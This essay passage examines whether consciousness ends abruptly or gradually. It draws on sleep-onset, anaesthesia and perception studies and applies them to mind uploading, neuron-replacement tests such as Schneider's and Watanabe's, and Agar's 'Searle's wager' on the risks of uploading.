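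Averages can be misleading in all of this research. Suppose a hundred patients each lose consciousness in an instant, but at slightly different doses. The proportion still awake will fall smoothly as the dose rises, even though no patient lost consciousness gradually. To find out whether consciousness is lost abruptly, researchers have to look at individual people, and often at individual moments.

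### Falling asleep

Sleep scientists have generally regarded falling asleep as a continuous process. In *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025) examined home electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, from 1,011 people (average age 69). They divided each recording into six-second pieces and calculated 50 features of each piece, such as the strength of particular rhythms. They treated these features as coordinates and measured how far each piece was from the person's typical position just after falling asleep, which they called the sleep distance.

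The average sleep distance stayed fairly level until about ten minutes before sleep onset, then dropped steeply in the last few minutes. An equation with the same kind of tipping point as Sebastián and Martínez's equation for vividness matched the average curve closely (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). It put the tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep onset, when 94 per cent of the participants still counted as awake by the usual criteria. The equation matched individual curves less closely, with an average R² of 0.69 among 603 people who stayed asleep fairly consistently afterwards.

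Systems near a tipping point recover slowly from small disturbances. Li and colleagues found signs of this slowing in the minutes before the drop. When they repeated the analysis with a false sleep onset, set at half the time each person took to fall asleep, the drop disappeared. But they did not compare their equation with any others, so a different one might fit just as well.

A likely mechanism is that some groups of brain cells promote waking, others promote sleep, and the two kinds inhibit each other. When the sleep-promoting cells become slightly more active, they suppress the wake-promoting cells and so receive less inhibition from them, which quickly turns a small advantage into a large one.

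Li and colleagues also tried to predict the tipping point in 36 younger adults, using recordings from 267 nights in a sleep laboratory. They used one night to find the sleep distance at which a person tipped, then noted when the same person crossed that distance on other nights. On average, the predicted tipping point was 0.82 minutes later than the one they calculated afterwards from the full recording, with a standard deviation of 2.14 minutes. The method gave no valid prediction in 13 per cent of cases. Nautilus' *Falling asleep is more like plunging off a cliff than we thought* presumably relies on this average when it claims that researchers can predict the moment to within 49 seconds. But early and late predictions partly cancel out in the average, and many individual predictions must have been wrong by two minutes or more. The study's headline accuracy of over 0.95 measures how closely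 the predicted curve of sleep distance resembled the recorded one, not how accurately the method timed the tipping point.

The drop in sleep distance takes several minutes, and the brain passes through intermediate distances on the way. Nir Grossman, who led the study, therefore drew too strong a contrast when he described falling asleep as "a bifurcation, not a gradual process".

Experience doesn't necessarily stop after the drop, either. *Understanding conscious experiences during sleep* (Michalak, Picard-Deland and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of experiences in sleep, from fleeting images to full dreams. In *Targeted dream incubation at sleep onset can influence later dream content*, experimenters encouraged 11 people to dream about trees and woke them repeatedly within minutes of their drifting off. All 11 reported at least one dream with a tree in it. People also dream in stage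 N2, which Li and colleagues used to define sleep onset. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* has a separate category for sleepers who feel that they were dreaming but can't remember what about. The tipping point may therefore be where people lose awareness of their surroundings but continue to have some kind of experience.

### Going under and coming round

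Anaesthesia is a better test than sleep of how a brain responds to a smooth change, because anaesthetists can control the dose. Pullon, Warnaby and Sleigh (2022), in *Propofol-induced Unresponsiveness Is Associated with a Brain Network Phase Transition*, reanalysed recordings from 16 volunteers who received slowly increasing amounts of propofol, a common anaesthetic. The estimated concentration in their brains reached 4 micrograms per millilitre after 40 minutes. Every 15 seconds, the volunteers had to press a button as part of a word task.

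Around the time the volunteers stopped responding, the connections among signals from 31 electrodes changed sharply, typically while the anaesthetic concentration rose by 0.2 to 0.4 micrograms per millilitre. If the concentration was rising steadily, that took two to four minutes. In some measures, fast rhythms changed before slow ones, at lower concentrations. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure of how well synchrony at ten cycles per second connected the whole network rose by 0.27 around the loss of responsiveness and by another 0.15 as anaesthesia deepened. Pullon, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information*, had already found an abrupt fall in how well activity at one electrode predicted later activity at another.

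If anaesthesia involves a tipping point, the dose that puts an animal under should be higher than the dose at which it wakes. This difference is called hysteresis. Friedman, Sun and colleagues (2010), in *A Conserved Behavioral State Barrier Impedes Transitions between Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness and Wakefulness*, looked for it in mice and fruit flies. They counted a mouse as anaesthetised when it no longer turned over after being placed on its back, and a fly when it stopped moving for at least five minutes.

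| Animal and gas | Concentration that put half of them under | Concentration at which half had woken |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, halothane | 0.77% | 0.27% |
| Mice, isoflurane | 0.90% | 0.83% |
| Flies, halothane | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Flies, isoflurane | 0.43% | 0.29% |

A mouse breathing 0.4 per cent halothane could therefore be awake or anaesthetised, depending on which it was before. Friedman and colleagues found less gas in the mice's brains at the waking concentration than at the one that had put them under, so gas lingering in the brain after the experimenters turned it down doesn't explain the gap between the two concentrations. Genes also affected the gap. Mice that couldn't make noradrenaline, a chemical that promotes wakefulness, went under at 0.77 per cent isoflurane and woke only at 0.37 per cent. Restoring noradrenaline in their brains brought the gap back to normal.

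The two paths also differed in steepness. On the curves that Friedman and colleagues fitted for halothane, raising the dose by about 15 per cent increases the share of mice that are anaesthetised from 10 to 90 per cent. Bringing the share back down to 10 per cent requires cutting the dose by more than two-thirds. These curves describe groups, so a steep one could mean only that the mice were very alike. *Analysis of stochastic fluctuations in responsiveness* gives a better idea of what happens in one animal. It describes mice and zebrafish that switched at random between responding and not responding at a constant drug level, although they were more likely to stay in their current state than to leave it. So an individual animal may have no exact dose at which it stops responding.

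Hysteresis is harder to establish in people, because researchers can't directly measure how much of a drug is in a living person's brain. Luppi, Spindler and colleagues (2021), in *The Inert Brain*, explain that the level in the brain lags behind the level in the blood, which can make hysteresis appear where there is none. They add that a mathematical correction for the lag can hide real hysteresis. They report that one team found hysteresis with the gas sevoflurane combined with an opioid, but not with propofol. They also suggest that hysteresis is a form of the grogginess that follows sleep. A drowsy brain needs less anaesthetic to stay unconscious, so the dose would have to fall lower before the person woke.

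The answer may also depend on what researchers measure. In *Brain dynamics exhibit scale-dependent reversibility during consciousness transitions*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave rats propofol while recording local electrical activity and scanning the whole brain. As the rats recovered, local activity and the links between pairs of regions largely retraced their earlier path, but the organisation of the brain as a whole took a different path.

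None of these measurements detects experience itself. Kordas (2026) reports in the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* that people going under with propofol stop responding to clicks before they stop responding to words, so the apparent moment of loss depends on what the experimenter plays. Volunteers who had become unresponsive on ketamine later described vivid experiences, unlike volunteers at a comparable stage on propofol or xenon. Anaesthetics can also block memory separately from causing sedation, so a patient who remembers nothing may have had no experience or may have forgotten one.

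### Faint sounds and brief images

Global workspace theory predicts that awareness of a faint stimulus is all-or-none. On this theory, activity in the sensory areas either dies away or spreads to a wide network whose parts keep one another active, which supporters call ignition. Early support came from experiments on the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second that follows 200 to 500 milliseconds later. When the second target was a word, brain responses more than 250 milliseconds after it appeared were either strong or absent, matching whether people said they had seen it.

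In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) tested the prediction with simpler stimuli. Twenty people listened for vowels in continuous noise at five levels of loudness, with 160 trials at each level. They identified each vowel and rated how audible it was while the researchers recorded their EEG.

The researchers looked at how much the responses varied from trial to trial. A barely audible vowel could produce an average response of 5 because every trial produces about 5, or because half the trials produce 10 and the other half produce 0. Only the second pattern is all-or-none, and its responses vary much more. During roughly the first 250 milliseconds after a vowel, the responses grew with loudness and showed no extra variability near the threshold of hearing. From then until about 700 milliseconds, responses near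 the threshold split into a high group and a low group. On most trials in the high group, people said they had heard the vowel.

Sergent and colleagues then removed the listening task, because the split might have come from deciding what to report. The same people heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks, and the experimenters occasionally asked what was on their minds. The split remained, and it helped predict whether they would say they had been thinking of the sound. The P300, a brain response that supporters of the theory had linked to consciousness, disappeared without the listening task, so Sergent and colleagues proposed revising the theory. Their result is good evidence that the split doesn't depend on making a report.

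Other researchers find that awareness comes in degrees. Ramsøy and Overgaard showed people simple shapes for between 16 and 192 milliseconds and asked them to devise their own way of rating how clearly they saw them. *Seeing without Seeing?* reports that everyone chose a scale with several points, and that they largely agreed on four: "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image". The more clearly people said they saw a shape, the faster and more accurately they named it. *Early Local Activity in Temporal Areas Reflects Graded Content of Visual Perception* reports that EEG responses also differed between the levels of the scale, including an early response that it associates with experience itself.

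Defenders of all-or-none awareness can accept these ratings, because someone who reports a weak glimpse may be fully conscious of something blurry. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* makes this point and concludes that current methods cannot distinguish all-or-none awareness of graded contents from graded awareness. Sergent and colleagues also regard the early, graded brain activity as processing that comes before consciousness. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* criticises the wording of the rating scale as ambiguous. The scale's description of a "clear experience" includes having no doubt about one's answer, so a high rating may reflect confidence as well as clarity.

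Defenders of graded awareness can reply that words may produce sharper divisions than simple shapes, since a reader tends either to recognise a word or to miss it. The rating scale may also matter. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* notes that some of the studies that found a sharp division used 21-point scales labelled only at the ends, which gave people little help in describing what lay between. Sergent and colleagues' scale was also labelled only at the ends, and listeners were told to use the left half if they doubted that there was a vowel and the right half if they were certain. Those instructions could have pushed the ratings into two clusters, but they can't easily explain the split in brain activity when people had nothing to rate.

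The two sets of results are compatible if a stimulus enters awareness all at once but can then be more or less vivid. Sergent and colleagues' own data fit this, because the response to vowels that people heard still grew with loudness, while the response to vowels they missed stayed close to the response to noise alone. But someone who misses a vowel still hears the noise and sees the screen, so even if every sound enters awareness all at once, consciousness as a whole may not have a sharp boundary.

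### From living brains to replaced ones

In sleep and anaesthesia, ordinary physiology can turn a slow, smooth change into a fast transition. This weakens Chalmers's objection that a sudden loss of consciousness would need a strange discontinuity in the laws of nature.

The findings on sleep, anaesthesia and perception give much less support to the idea that a perfect replacement could end consciousness suddenly. When someone falls asleep, is anaesthetised or misses a sound, their neurons behave differently, whereas Chalmers's chips do exactly what the neurons would have done. If surgeons replaced half of Dave's brain, it would still reach its tipping point when he fell asleep, and he would still miss the same faint vowels. The same would be true of Robot, whether or not it experienced the vowels it reported hearing. A biological theorist who expects consciousness to vanish while every signal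 stays the same therefore can't cite sleep as an example.

The evidence, like Sebastián and Martínez's equation, applies better to inaccurate copies and to edits that change how an upload works. The results from mice on halothane suggest that a collapse caused by such edits could be hard to reverse. But the collapse would probably be obvious, because the upload would stop responding normally.

Even a fast transition can span many steps. The sharp changes on propofol took up about 5 to 10 per cent of the range of concentrations in the experiment. The same share of a neuron-by-neuron replacement would be roughly four to nine billion neurons. Replacing one particular neuron could still be what ends consciousness, but button presses every 15 seconds and estimated drug levels are far too coarse to reveal such a precise threshold.

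Even if there were an exact tipping point, there would still be the intermediate period that Mogensen pointed out in Sebastián and Martínez's equation. Experience during that period might be faint, borderline or as vivid as ever. Researchers can't find out which by asking the sleeper, because the question may wake the sleeper, who then has to describe the earlier state from memory.

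## Whether the step that loses consciousness could be found

Someone who expected consciousness to end at a particular step would want to identify that step before taking it. McCluskey asks what research would identify the change that removes X and document it so clearly that nobody makes it by mistake. Whether such research would succeed depends partly on why people might neglect X, and he considers three possible reasons.

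X may be impossible to observe, in which case we would never know whether we had lost it. Or people may care about X only in the abstract. McCluskey compares them to people who fear that cameras steal souls but lose interest in their souls once cameras become useful. He takes this inconsistency as evidence that X isn't very important to them. But people can disregard a threat to something they value. Many smokers who want to live stop thinking about lung cancer when someone offers them a cigarette.

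McCluskey worries more that X is real but hard to measure, like happiness. Farming, and later the industrial revolution, may have made people less happy in ways that were hard to undo. Farming took thousands of years to spread, so nobody lived long enough to compare the old life with the new one. He thinks that even if people had known, preventing the change would have taken unusual global coordination.

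He suggests studying happiness and life satisfaction, experimenting on ems, and working out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. He doesn't trust self-reports alone, so researchers would have to check them against behaviour and use a fairly sophisticated model to decide which to believe when the two conflicted. This could work for happiness, because behaviour can contradict a report, as when a man says he is content but can't get out of bed. It is much less promising for consciousness, because an upload that had lost consciousness might still say it was conscious and behave as if it were, leaving no conflict to investigate.

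### Searching by halves

If somebody did build a perfect test for consciousness, researchers could find a single critical step among 86 billion neuron replacements with only 37 tests. They would start with the system halfway through the series, which has 43 billion artificial neurons. If it was conscious, the critical step would have to come later, so they would next test the system with 64.5 billion. If it wasn't, they would go back to the one with 21.5 billion. Each test halves the range, and 37 tests are enough because 2³⁷ is about 137 billion. Programmers use the same method to find which of thousands of edits broke a program. It would suit uploads well, since their owners could store every earlier version.

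An imperfect test causes more trouble than one might expect. If it errs 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all 37 results are right is 0.9³⁷, or about 2 per cent, and a single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half for good. The researchers could run the test nine times at each stage and go with the majority. The majority is wrong only when at least five of the nine results are wrong, which has a probability of

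Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0009.

Over 37 stages this takes 333 tests and leaves about a 3 per cent chance of ending at the wrong step.

Repeating a test helps only if its errors are independent. A test that relies on what the patient says or does will make the same error every time, because the chips preserve behaviour and every system in the series will pass. Researchers who began by assuming that the all-silicon system was unconscious would keep searching the later half of the series and conclude that the 86-billionth replacement ended consciousness, even if they ran the test nine thousand times at each stage.

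The search also assumes that consciousness disappears only once. Suppose it disappears after 20 billion replacements, returns after 30 billion and disappears for good after 50 billion. In the first test, at 43 billion, the researchers find that the patient is conscious, so they test only later systems. They find the step at 50 billion but miss the earlier gap.

How the researchers reach each system can matter too. In Sebastián and Martínez's tipping-point equation, undoing the last change is not enough to restore lost experience. If replacing all of a patient's neurons lowers L evenly from 1 to −1, experience ends after about 54 billion replacements but returns only when fewer than 43 billion neurons are artificial. Researchers who moved one patient back and forth along the series would find him conscious at 43 billion and unconscious at 64.5 billion. As they put living neurons back, he would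 still be unconscious at 54, 48 and 46 billion. They would conclude that the critical step was close to 43 billion, almost 11 billion replacements too early. To avoid this mistake, they would have to approach every system from the all-living end of the series, with a new patient or a restored backup each time.

Even a correct result might not be much use as a warning to others. Suppose that either of two loops of activity, A and B, is enough to keep an upload conscious. An engineer who cuts A and then B will find that consciousness ended when she cut B, and she will record the removal of A as harmless. Another engineer, whose upload lost B years ago, might then cut A, believing it safe, and end that upload's consciousness. To prevent such mistakes, the records would have to show which combinations of edits are dangerous, and 37 tests on one upload can't establish that.

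When the loss is piecemeal, halving finds no critical step because there isn't one. An upload with 600,000 of its original million features doesn't simply have or lack X. The researchers could ask a sharper question, and 20 tests would be enough to find the trade that changes the answer. Asking whether every feature remained would lead them to the first trade, and asking whether any remained would lead them to the last. If they asked whether at least half remained, they would arrive at trade number 500,001, which removed one minor feature, just as the trade before it did. That trade is special only because the researchers chose one half as the limit. The same is true of a single feature that fades, since somebody has to decide how faint it must be to count as lost.

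To find out when each feature disappeared, researchers would need a list of the features and a separate test for each one. At 20 runs per test, that could take 20 million runs. Even with a complete history of the losses, they would still have to decide at which point the upload had lost too much.

### Replacing a piece and asking the patient

In *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a chip test that people could take themselves. Surgeons replace a part of someone's brain that underlies conscious experience with a chip. The person pays attention to whether anything feels different, and neuroscientists look for strange deficits. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes how this could continue, one chip at a time, until the whole brain is silicon. At each stage the subject considers whether any part of their experience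 has gone, and if so, the surgeons stop. Each chip has to be smaller than any region that a leading theory considers crucial, so that any loss would be gradual and the subject would still be conscious enough to notice it.

If the subject notices no change, Schneider concludes that chips of that kind might be the right material for consciousness. She doesn't conclude that every machine made of them is conscious, because a machine might lack anything like working memory, attention or a brain stem. If designers tried one kind of chip after another for ten years, perhaps including carbon nanotubes, and every chip left a deficit, she would regard this as strong evidence that machines made of those materials are not conscious.

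Udell and Schwitzgebel object that people who doubt what a fully silicon woman says about her experience have similar grounds to doubt what she said halfway through the replacement. Schwitzgebel later made the same objection to Chalmers's argument about Joe. If a well-made chip takes over a region that normally produces the feeling of thirst, the woman will judge that she is thirsty whether or not she feels it. Replacing her brain gradually doesn't solve this problem, since people sometimes fall into an error more easily in small steps than all at once.

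Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, extend the objection to experiments in general. They argue that all tests of consciousness ultimately rely on people's reports or other behaviour. If living tissue matters only because of what it is made of, a chip that replaced it could process information in exactly the same way, and the patient would report no change even if consciousness had gone. They accept that this view could be true, but think no experiment could support it.

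A contrasting view is that living tissue matters because it processes information in ways that machines can't. Experiments can test this view if its supporters name a feature that only living things have and show that consciousness changes when that feature does. So far they have done at most half of this. Researchers have linked consciousness to dendritic integration, the way a neuron's branches combine incoming signals, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same.

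Klatzmann and Doerig think real patients are beginning to raise the problem. Researchers put electrodes into the visual area of a blind patient's brain, and the patient reported seeing simple shapes or flashes. They say anyone who thinks only the material matters must always doubt such reports. This seems too strong, because the electrodes stimulated the patient's own neurons, so a biological theorist can say that living tissue produced the experience. The problem would arise if a chip did the work of those neurons and the patient still reported seeing.

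The distinction between material and processing also affects what we could conclude from ten years of failed chips. A patient can report a deficit only if the chip has changed the signals that reach the rest of the brain. Repeated failure would therefore suggest that designers couldn't make chips do what neurons do, but we still wouldn't know whether a chip that did everything neurons do would support experience. We would learn even less from a single failure because, as Udell and Schwitzgebel point out, the surgeons might have wired the chip badly.

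The chip test could still be very useful for catching bad copies. If a man says that the left side of the room has vanished, or that coffee no longer smells of anything, his surgeons should stop. Udell and Schwitzgebel also suggest using the test to check whether a replacement has the brain's internal organization as well as its outward behaviour. An upload made in one go might behave normally while working very differently inside, for example by sending signals only forwards, with no loops. During gradual replacement, every chip has to work with living neighbours that need signals back, so such a difference would be more likely to cause noticeable problems. However, the test could miss more if the chips are larger, because a large chip could send all the right signals to its neighbours and have no loops inside it.

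### Joining half a brain to a machine

*Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (2014), by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, proposes replacing one hemisphere of the brain with a machine all at once and asking the subject what they see. Each hemisphere handles the opposite half of the visual field. Roger Sperry observed that patients seem to have two separate streams of consciousness after surgeons cut the fibres between their hemispheres. Watanabe infers that each hemisphere produces its own visual experience in an intact brain too. According to *Career Exploration* (2020), the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's announcement of one of his lectures, the subject would check whether the left and right visual fields appeared as a unified whole. If they did, Watanabe would conclude that the machine was conscious and that its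 consciousness had joined the subject's own.

His laboratory at the University of Tokyo proposes to cut the three bundles of fibres that connect the hemispheres and insert a thin, double-sided sheet of electrodes. A coating of biological tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the sheet, which could then read from and write to them.

An ordinary visual implant can send a detailed picture into living brain areas, which may then do all of the seeing. Watanabe instead relies on the common assumption that the fibres between the hemispheres don't carry the full picture. Suppose a woman with an artificial right hemisphere looks down a street and sees every spoke of a bicycle on her left. If the signals crossing into her living hemisphere contain too little detail for this, the artificial hemisphere must be contributing the experience itself.

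But her living hemisphere has to say what she sees. Suppose the machine looks at one of two faces, and the signals it sends to her living hemisphere are identical for both. If the woman can tell the faces apart, that hemisphere is giving different answers to the same input. Watanabe admits that this sounds strange and clearly violates the laws of physics, though he thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains. If the signals differ, there is no conflict with physics, but an unconscious machine could send those same signals and get the same answers from her, so the test has the same weakness as Schneider's.

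Watanabe tries to avoid this problem with a hypothesis about chaos. He divides brain activity into a time-averaged part, which determines what a person experiences, and rapid fluctuations, which he identifies with consciousness itself. A small local change in the averaged activity disturbs the fluctuations everywhere, including in the other hemisphere. Tracing the disturbance back to its cause would require knowing the starting state of every neuron with infinite precision, so he argues that what crosses between the hemispheres isn't information in the normal sense.

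This doesn't remove the difficulty. If the woman names the right face in 95 trials out of 100, the movements of her mouth carry information about the faces. Either something that reached her living hemisphere enabled her to name the faces correctly, in which case an unconscious machine might imitate it, or nothing did, and her success cannot be explained.

Watanabe also describes a more modest experiment on animals. Researchers would keep both living hemispheres but replace the connection between them with an artificial one that could filter out the fluctuations. The animal would have to compare a shape on its left with one on its right. If it succeeded with the full connection and failed with the filtered one, he would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. That result would suggest that the fluctuations help the hemispheres share visual information, but also that the fluctuations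 carry usable information after all. And an animal might be able to match two shapes without consciously experiencing them.

Nobody has yet carried out the test on a person. Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes the work as theoretical. In the accompanying interview, Watanabe expected that the hardware might be ready in a decade or so, and said that tuning a simulated network until its activity resembled that of a noisy mammalian brain would be harder. In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) still argues that researchers should test artificial consciousness by connecting it to their own brains and "seeing for ourselves".

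The test could expose some failures. A crude artificial hemisphere might send across only a label such as "bicycle", and the woman might say she knew there was a bicycle on her left but couldn't see it. Engineers could also load different versions of an upload's visual system into the artificial half, and use the halving method to find the edit that first made her report a gap. This search would find the edit that changed the signals to her living hemisphere, but it would miss any earlier edit that ended the machine's experience without changing those signals.

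### A tiny program that prints "I'm conscious"

Uploads could lose consciousness through editing even if the original scan was perfect. People on the forum LessWrong have discussed an argument about this, which they credit to the computer engineer Wei Dai. In the argument, an upload truthfully says "I'm conscious", and engineers then optimise its program little by little until all that remains is a tiny program that prints "I'm conscious". The tiny program isn't conscious, so consciousness must have disappeared along the way, but we can't tell which edit was harmful. This also gives us a reason to doubt the original upload, because uploading is itself a sort of compression that replaces each living neuron with a simpler description of what the neuron does.

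One commenter replied that the argument shows a danger only at the very end of the series of edits, after the program has lost all ability to introspect, and gives no reason to expect trouble at the start. The commenter added that uploading happens once, so friends can compare the upload with the person they knew, perhaps after giving it a convincing android body to keep its circumstances as similar as possible. A long run of small edits has no obvious point at which to make that comparison. The commenter agreed that overeager optimisation would be a serious concern once somebody was digital.

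Many small changes can be harder to detect than one large one. Suppose each edit alters an upload's answer to one question in 100,000. No reasonable comparison with the previous version would detect this, but after 10,000 edits as many as a tenth of the answers could differ from the original's. Engineers can detect the accumulated change by comparing each new version with the first. Edits are easier to check this way than scan-and-copy uploading, because they leave the earlier software intact, while the scan destroys the brain. Friends would then have only memories and recordings to compare with the upload.

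Both kinds of comparison rely on behaviour, which would reveal only the cruder losses. Asking the tiny program about its childhood, for example, would show that something had gone wrong. A later version of the argument avoids such obvious failures by imagining a computer that optimises the upload while running it. The computer observes what a fragment of the simulated brain does and replaces it with a smaller one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It also skips calculations that make no difference to behaviour at the time. Ordinary software tools already do similar things. A company that used such shortcuts to run uploads ten times faster might not tell its uploaded customers, who would behave as before.

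One participant objected that if such a change could remove consciousness, consciousness would have no effect on behaviour, which seemed to make it supernatural. Another answered that consciousness could cause the behaviour in the original while something else caused it in the compressed version. This answer is right, because the same effect can have different causes, as when a motor turns a wheel that someone used to turn by pedalling.

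It also matters which behaviour the optimiser has to preserve. If an upload has ten seconds left to run, it probably won't say anything about consciousness, and a program that reproduced only its actual outputs could be very small. So the optimiser would at least have to preserve everything the upload could have said in other circumstances, and nobody could check all of that by talking to it.

Asking the upload about consciousness wouldn't settle the matter either. Udell and Schwitzgebel describe another test, which Schneider developed with Edwin Turner. In it, an AI that has learned nothing about consciousness from people answers questions about topics such as swapping bodies or surviving death. An upload could not take this test fairly, because it would remember a lifetime of conversation about these topics.

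Researchers could learn more by examining why the upload says what it does. Similarly, Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest that if an AI system's good answers about consciousness turn out to come from simple associations between words, some theorists will have grounds for doubt, while a mechanism that resembles human introspection might reassure others. In an upload, engineers could trace the sentence "I'm conscious" back through the program. In early versions it might depend on processes that monitor the upload's perceptions and feelings, but in the last version it would be a stored string of text. The engineers could find the edit that cut the connection. That edit would be a reasonable place to suspect a loss of consciousness, but experience could have ended earlier, when the monitoring still worked but the upload no longer felt anything for it to monitor.

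## Deciding whether to upload: one large risk or many small losses

Anyone deciding whether to upload would have to do so without a test that could confirm the upload was conscious, because none exists. Someone who fears losing consciousness in one step risks all of it at once. If she fears losing it piece by piece instead, she may know fairly well what each edit would take from her, and she has to decide when to stop.

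### Searle's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that most people should not take the risk of uploading. He calls his argument Searle's wager, after Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite. John Searle imagined himself locked in a room, answering written questions in Chinese by following an English rule book. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them, and he thinks computers don't understand their answers either. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects that computers will think and that people who upload will become vastly more intelligent.

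| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Upload and destroy the brain | You live, with enormous enhancements | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |
| Refuse | You live, with the enhancements a brain can take | You live, with the enhancements a brain can take |

Agar thinks that someone who gives Kurzweil an 80 per cent chance of being right and Searle 20 per cent should still refuse. Whether that follows depends on how much better life as an upload would be. Let p be the probability that uploads are unconscious, B the value to a woman of staying biological, and U the value to her of life as a conscious upload. An unconscious upload is worth nothing to her, so uploading has the higher expected value if

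(1 − p) × U > B.

When p is 0.2, U only has to be more than 1.25 times B. Given what Kurzweil promises, that sounds easy.

Agar answers that U would not be much greater than B for the people who actually face the choice. He expects medicine to extend life dramatically before anyone can upload. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that new therapies will eventually raise life expectancy by more than a year each year, so that some people could live for a thousand years. Agar doesn't rely on de Grey's timetable, only on the guess that extending life this way is easier than uploading. People with such prospects would have much to lose, and biological enhancements would already satisfy most of their desires. He compares a one-in-ten chance of $1 million with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most of us would choose the better odds because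 the first million buys so much of what we want. He also fears that a radically enhanced mother might stop caring about her children, which most parents would find as chilling as being unable to protect them.

He makes an exception for people who are dying. If a patient could have one more year in her body or fifty as an upload, and values every year equally, uploading is the better choice unless she is more than 98 per cent sure that it would fail.

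In an earlier statement of the wager, Agar seemed to claim that any chance of death made uploading irrational. In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2011) objects that this principle can't guide anyone, because too many actions carry some risk of death. According to John Danaher's post on the website of the think tank IEET, Levy's examples include crossing the road and even the brain implants that Agar seems to favour, since replacing one part of a brain could conceivably end consciousness too. Levy also thinks that uploading is less likely to kill people than Agar supposes.

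Agar conceded the point about tiny risks. Danaher recounts in *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014) that Agar now argues the risk of uploading is large enough to matter, because well-informed people such as Searle reject machine consciousness and we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Agar imagines an all-knowing being who offers a bet on our philosophical beliefs, with a small cash prize if they are true and death if they are false. He is fairly sure that everything is physical but wouldn't bet his life on it. Danaher complains that this example merely restates the wager. The being's bet is also worse than uploading, which offers a much larger prize.

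Levy has another objection, which I find more damaging to Agar than the one about tiny risks.

In another IEET post, Danaher describes a choice between a certain £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the million, but a multimillionaire might prefer to gamble. People who already have centuries of health and sharper minds could be in the multimillionaire's position. Levy objects that Agar assumes these future people have long lives when he counts what they could lose, but uses our own more modest desires to value what they could gain. Agar replies that nobody can adopt a superintelligent being's point of view before becoming one. That is true, but Levy's argument depends only on the point of view of moderately enhanced people, which the people making the choice would already have.

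The wager is therefore good advice for someone who has a long, healthy life ahead and little desire for more, but it doesn't show that uploading is irrational for someone who wants much more than a brain can provide. Doubts about personal identity strengthen the case for refusing. If the woman gives a conscious upload only a 70 per cent chance of being her, her chance of surviving falls to 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, and U has to be almost 1.8 times B for uploading to be worthwhile. But Danaher warns that multiplying the probabilities of enough uncertain claims can make almost anything look improbable.

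Gradual replacement would let her take part of the risk for part of the benefit. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that silicon can't support consciousness, and that if it can't, the step that ends her consciousness is equally likely to come anywhere in the series. Replacing a tenth of her neurons would then carry a 2 per cent risk. Agar expects people to do something like this, replacing peripheral parts of the brain, such as those that process visual information, and keeping the parts they consider essential to conscious experience.

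### A one-in-ten risk and a certain loss of a tenth

If a life is worth 100 units, a 10 per cent chance of losing everything and a certain loss of 10 per cent both have an expected value of 90. Many people would still prefer the certain loss, and they needn't be making a mistake, because each extra unit may matter less to them than the one before. If a person's satisfaction is the square root of the total, for example, the gamble gives an expected satisfaction of 0.9 × √100, or 9, the same as a guaranteed 81 units. That person should prefer any certain loss of less than 19 per cent to the gamble.

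A partial loss also leaves someone who can try to repair it. For example, an upload who no longer enjoys music can ask the engineers to restore an earlier version of her hearing. An unconscious upload would report that everything was fine, so the engineers wouldn't know that anything needed repair.

The options differ even more when many people upload. If a million people each run an independent 10 per cent risk, perhaps because of random scanning faults, about 100,000 will lose consciousness, and the number will rarely be more than a thousand above or below that. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that silicon can't support consciousness at all, the expected number of losses is still 100,000, but either all million people will lose consciousness or none will for this reason.

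Making more copies doesn't protect against a danger that all the copies share. If ten copies of a woman each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being unconscious, there would be a one in ten billion chance that all ten were unconscious. If the danger comes from silicon itself, that chance is still one in ten. Running the copies on different kinds of hardware would help if integrated information theory is correct, since some hardware could then support consciousness and some could not, but it wouldn't help if only living systems can be conscious.

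New customers also can't take much comfort from a million earlier uploads, because all of them would recommend the procedure even if they were unconscious. By contrast, passengers trust a type of aircraft that has made a million safe flights because a serious fault would probably have caused a crash by now.

### How many trades to accept

In McCluskey's piecemeal case, each trade gives up one of a million valued features and doubles the rest, so if the value of a life is a simple sum, every trade is a gain until only two features remain. The gains don't have to be as large as a doubling. If each trade multiplies the remaining features by m, a trade made with n features left multiplies the total by

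m × (n − 1) / n.

This is a gain as long as n is greater than m/(m − 1). If each trade brings a 1 per cent improvement, the person should continue until 101 features are left. If each brings 0.1 per cent, she should continue until 1,001 are left, by which point she will have given up 99.9 per cent of what she started with.

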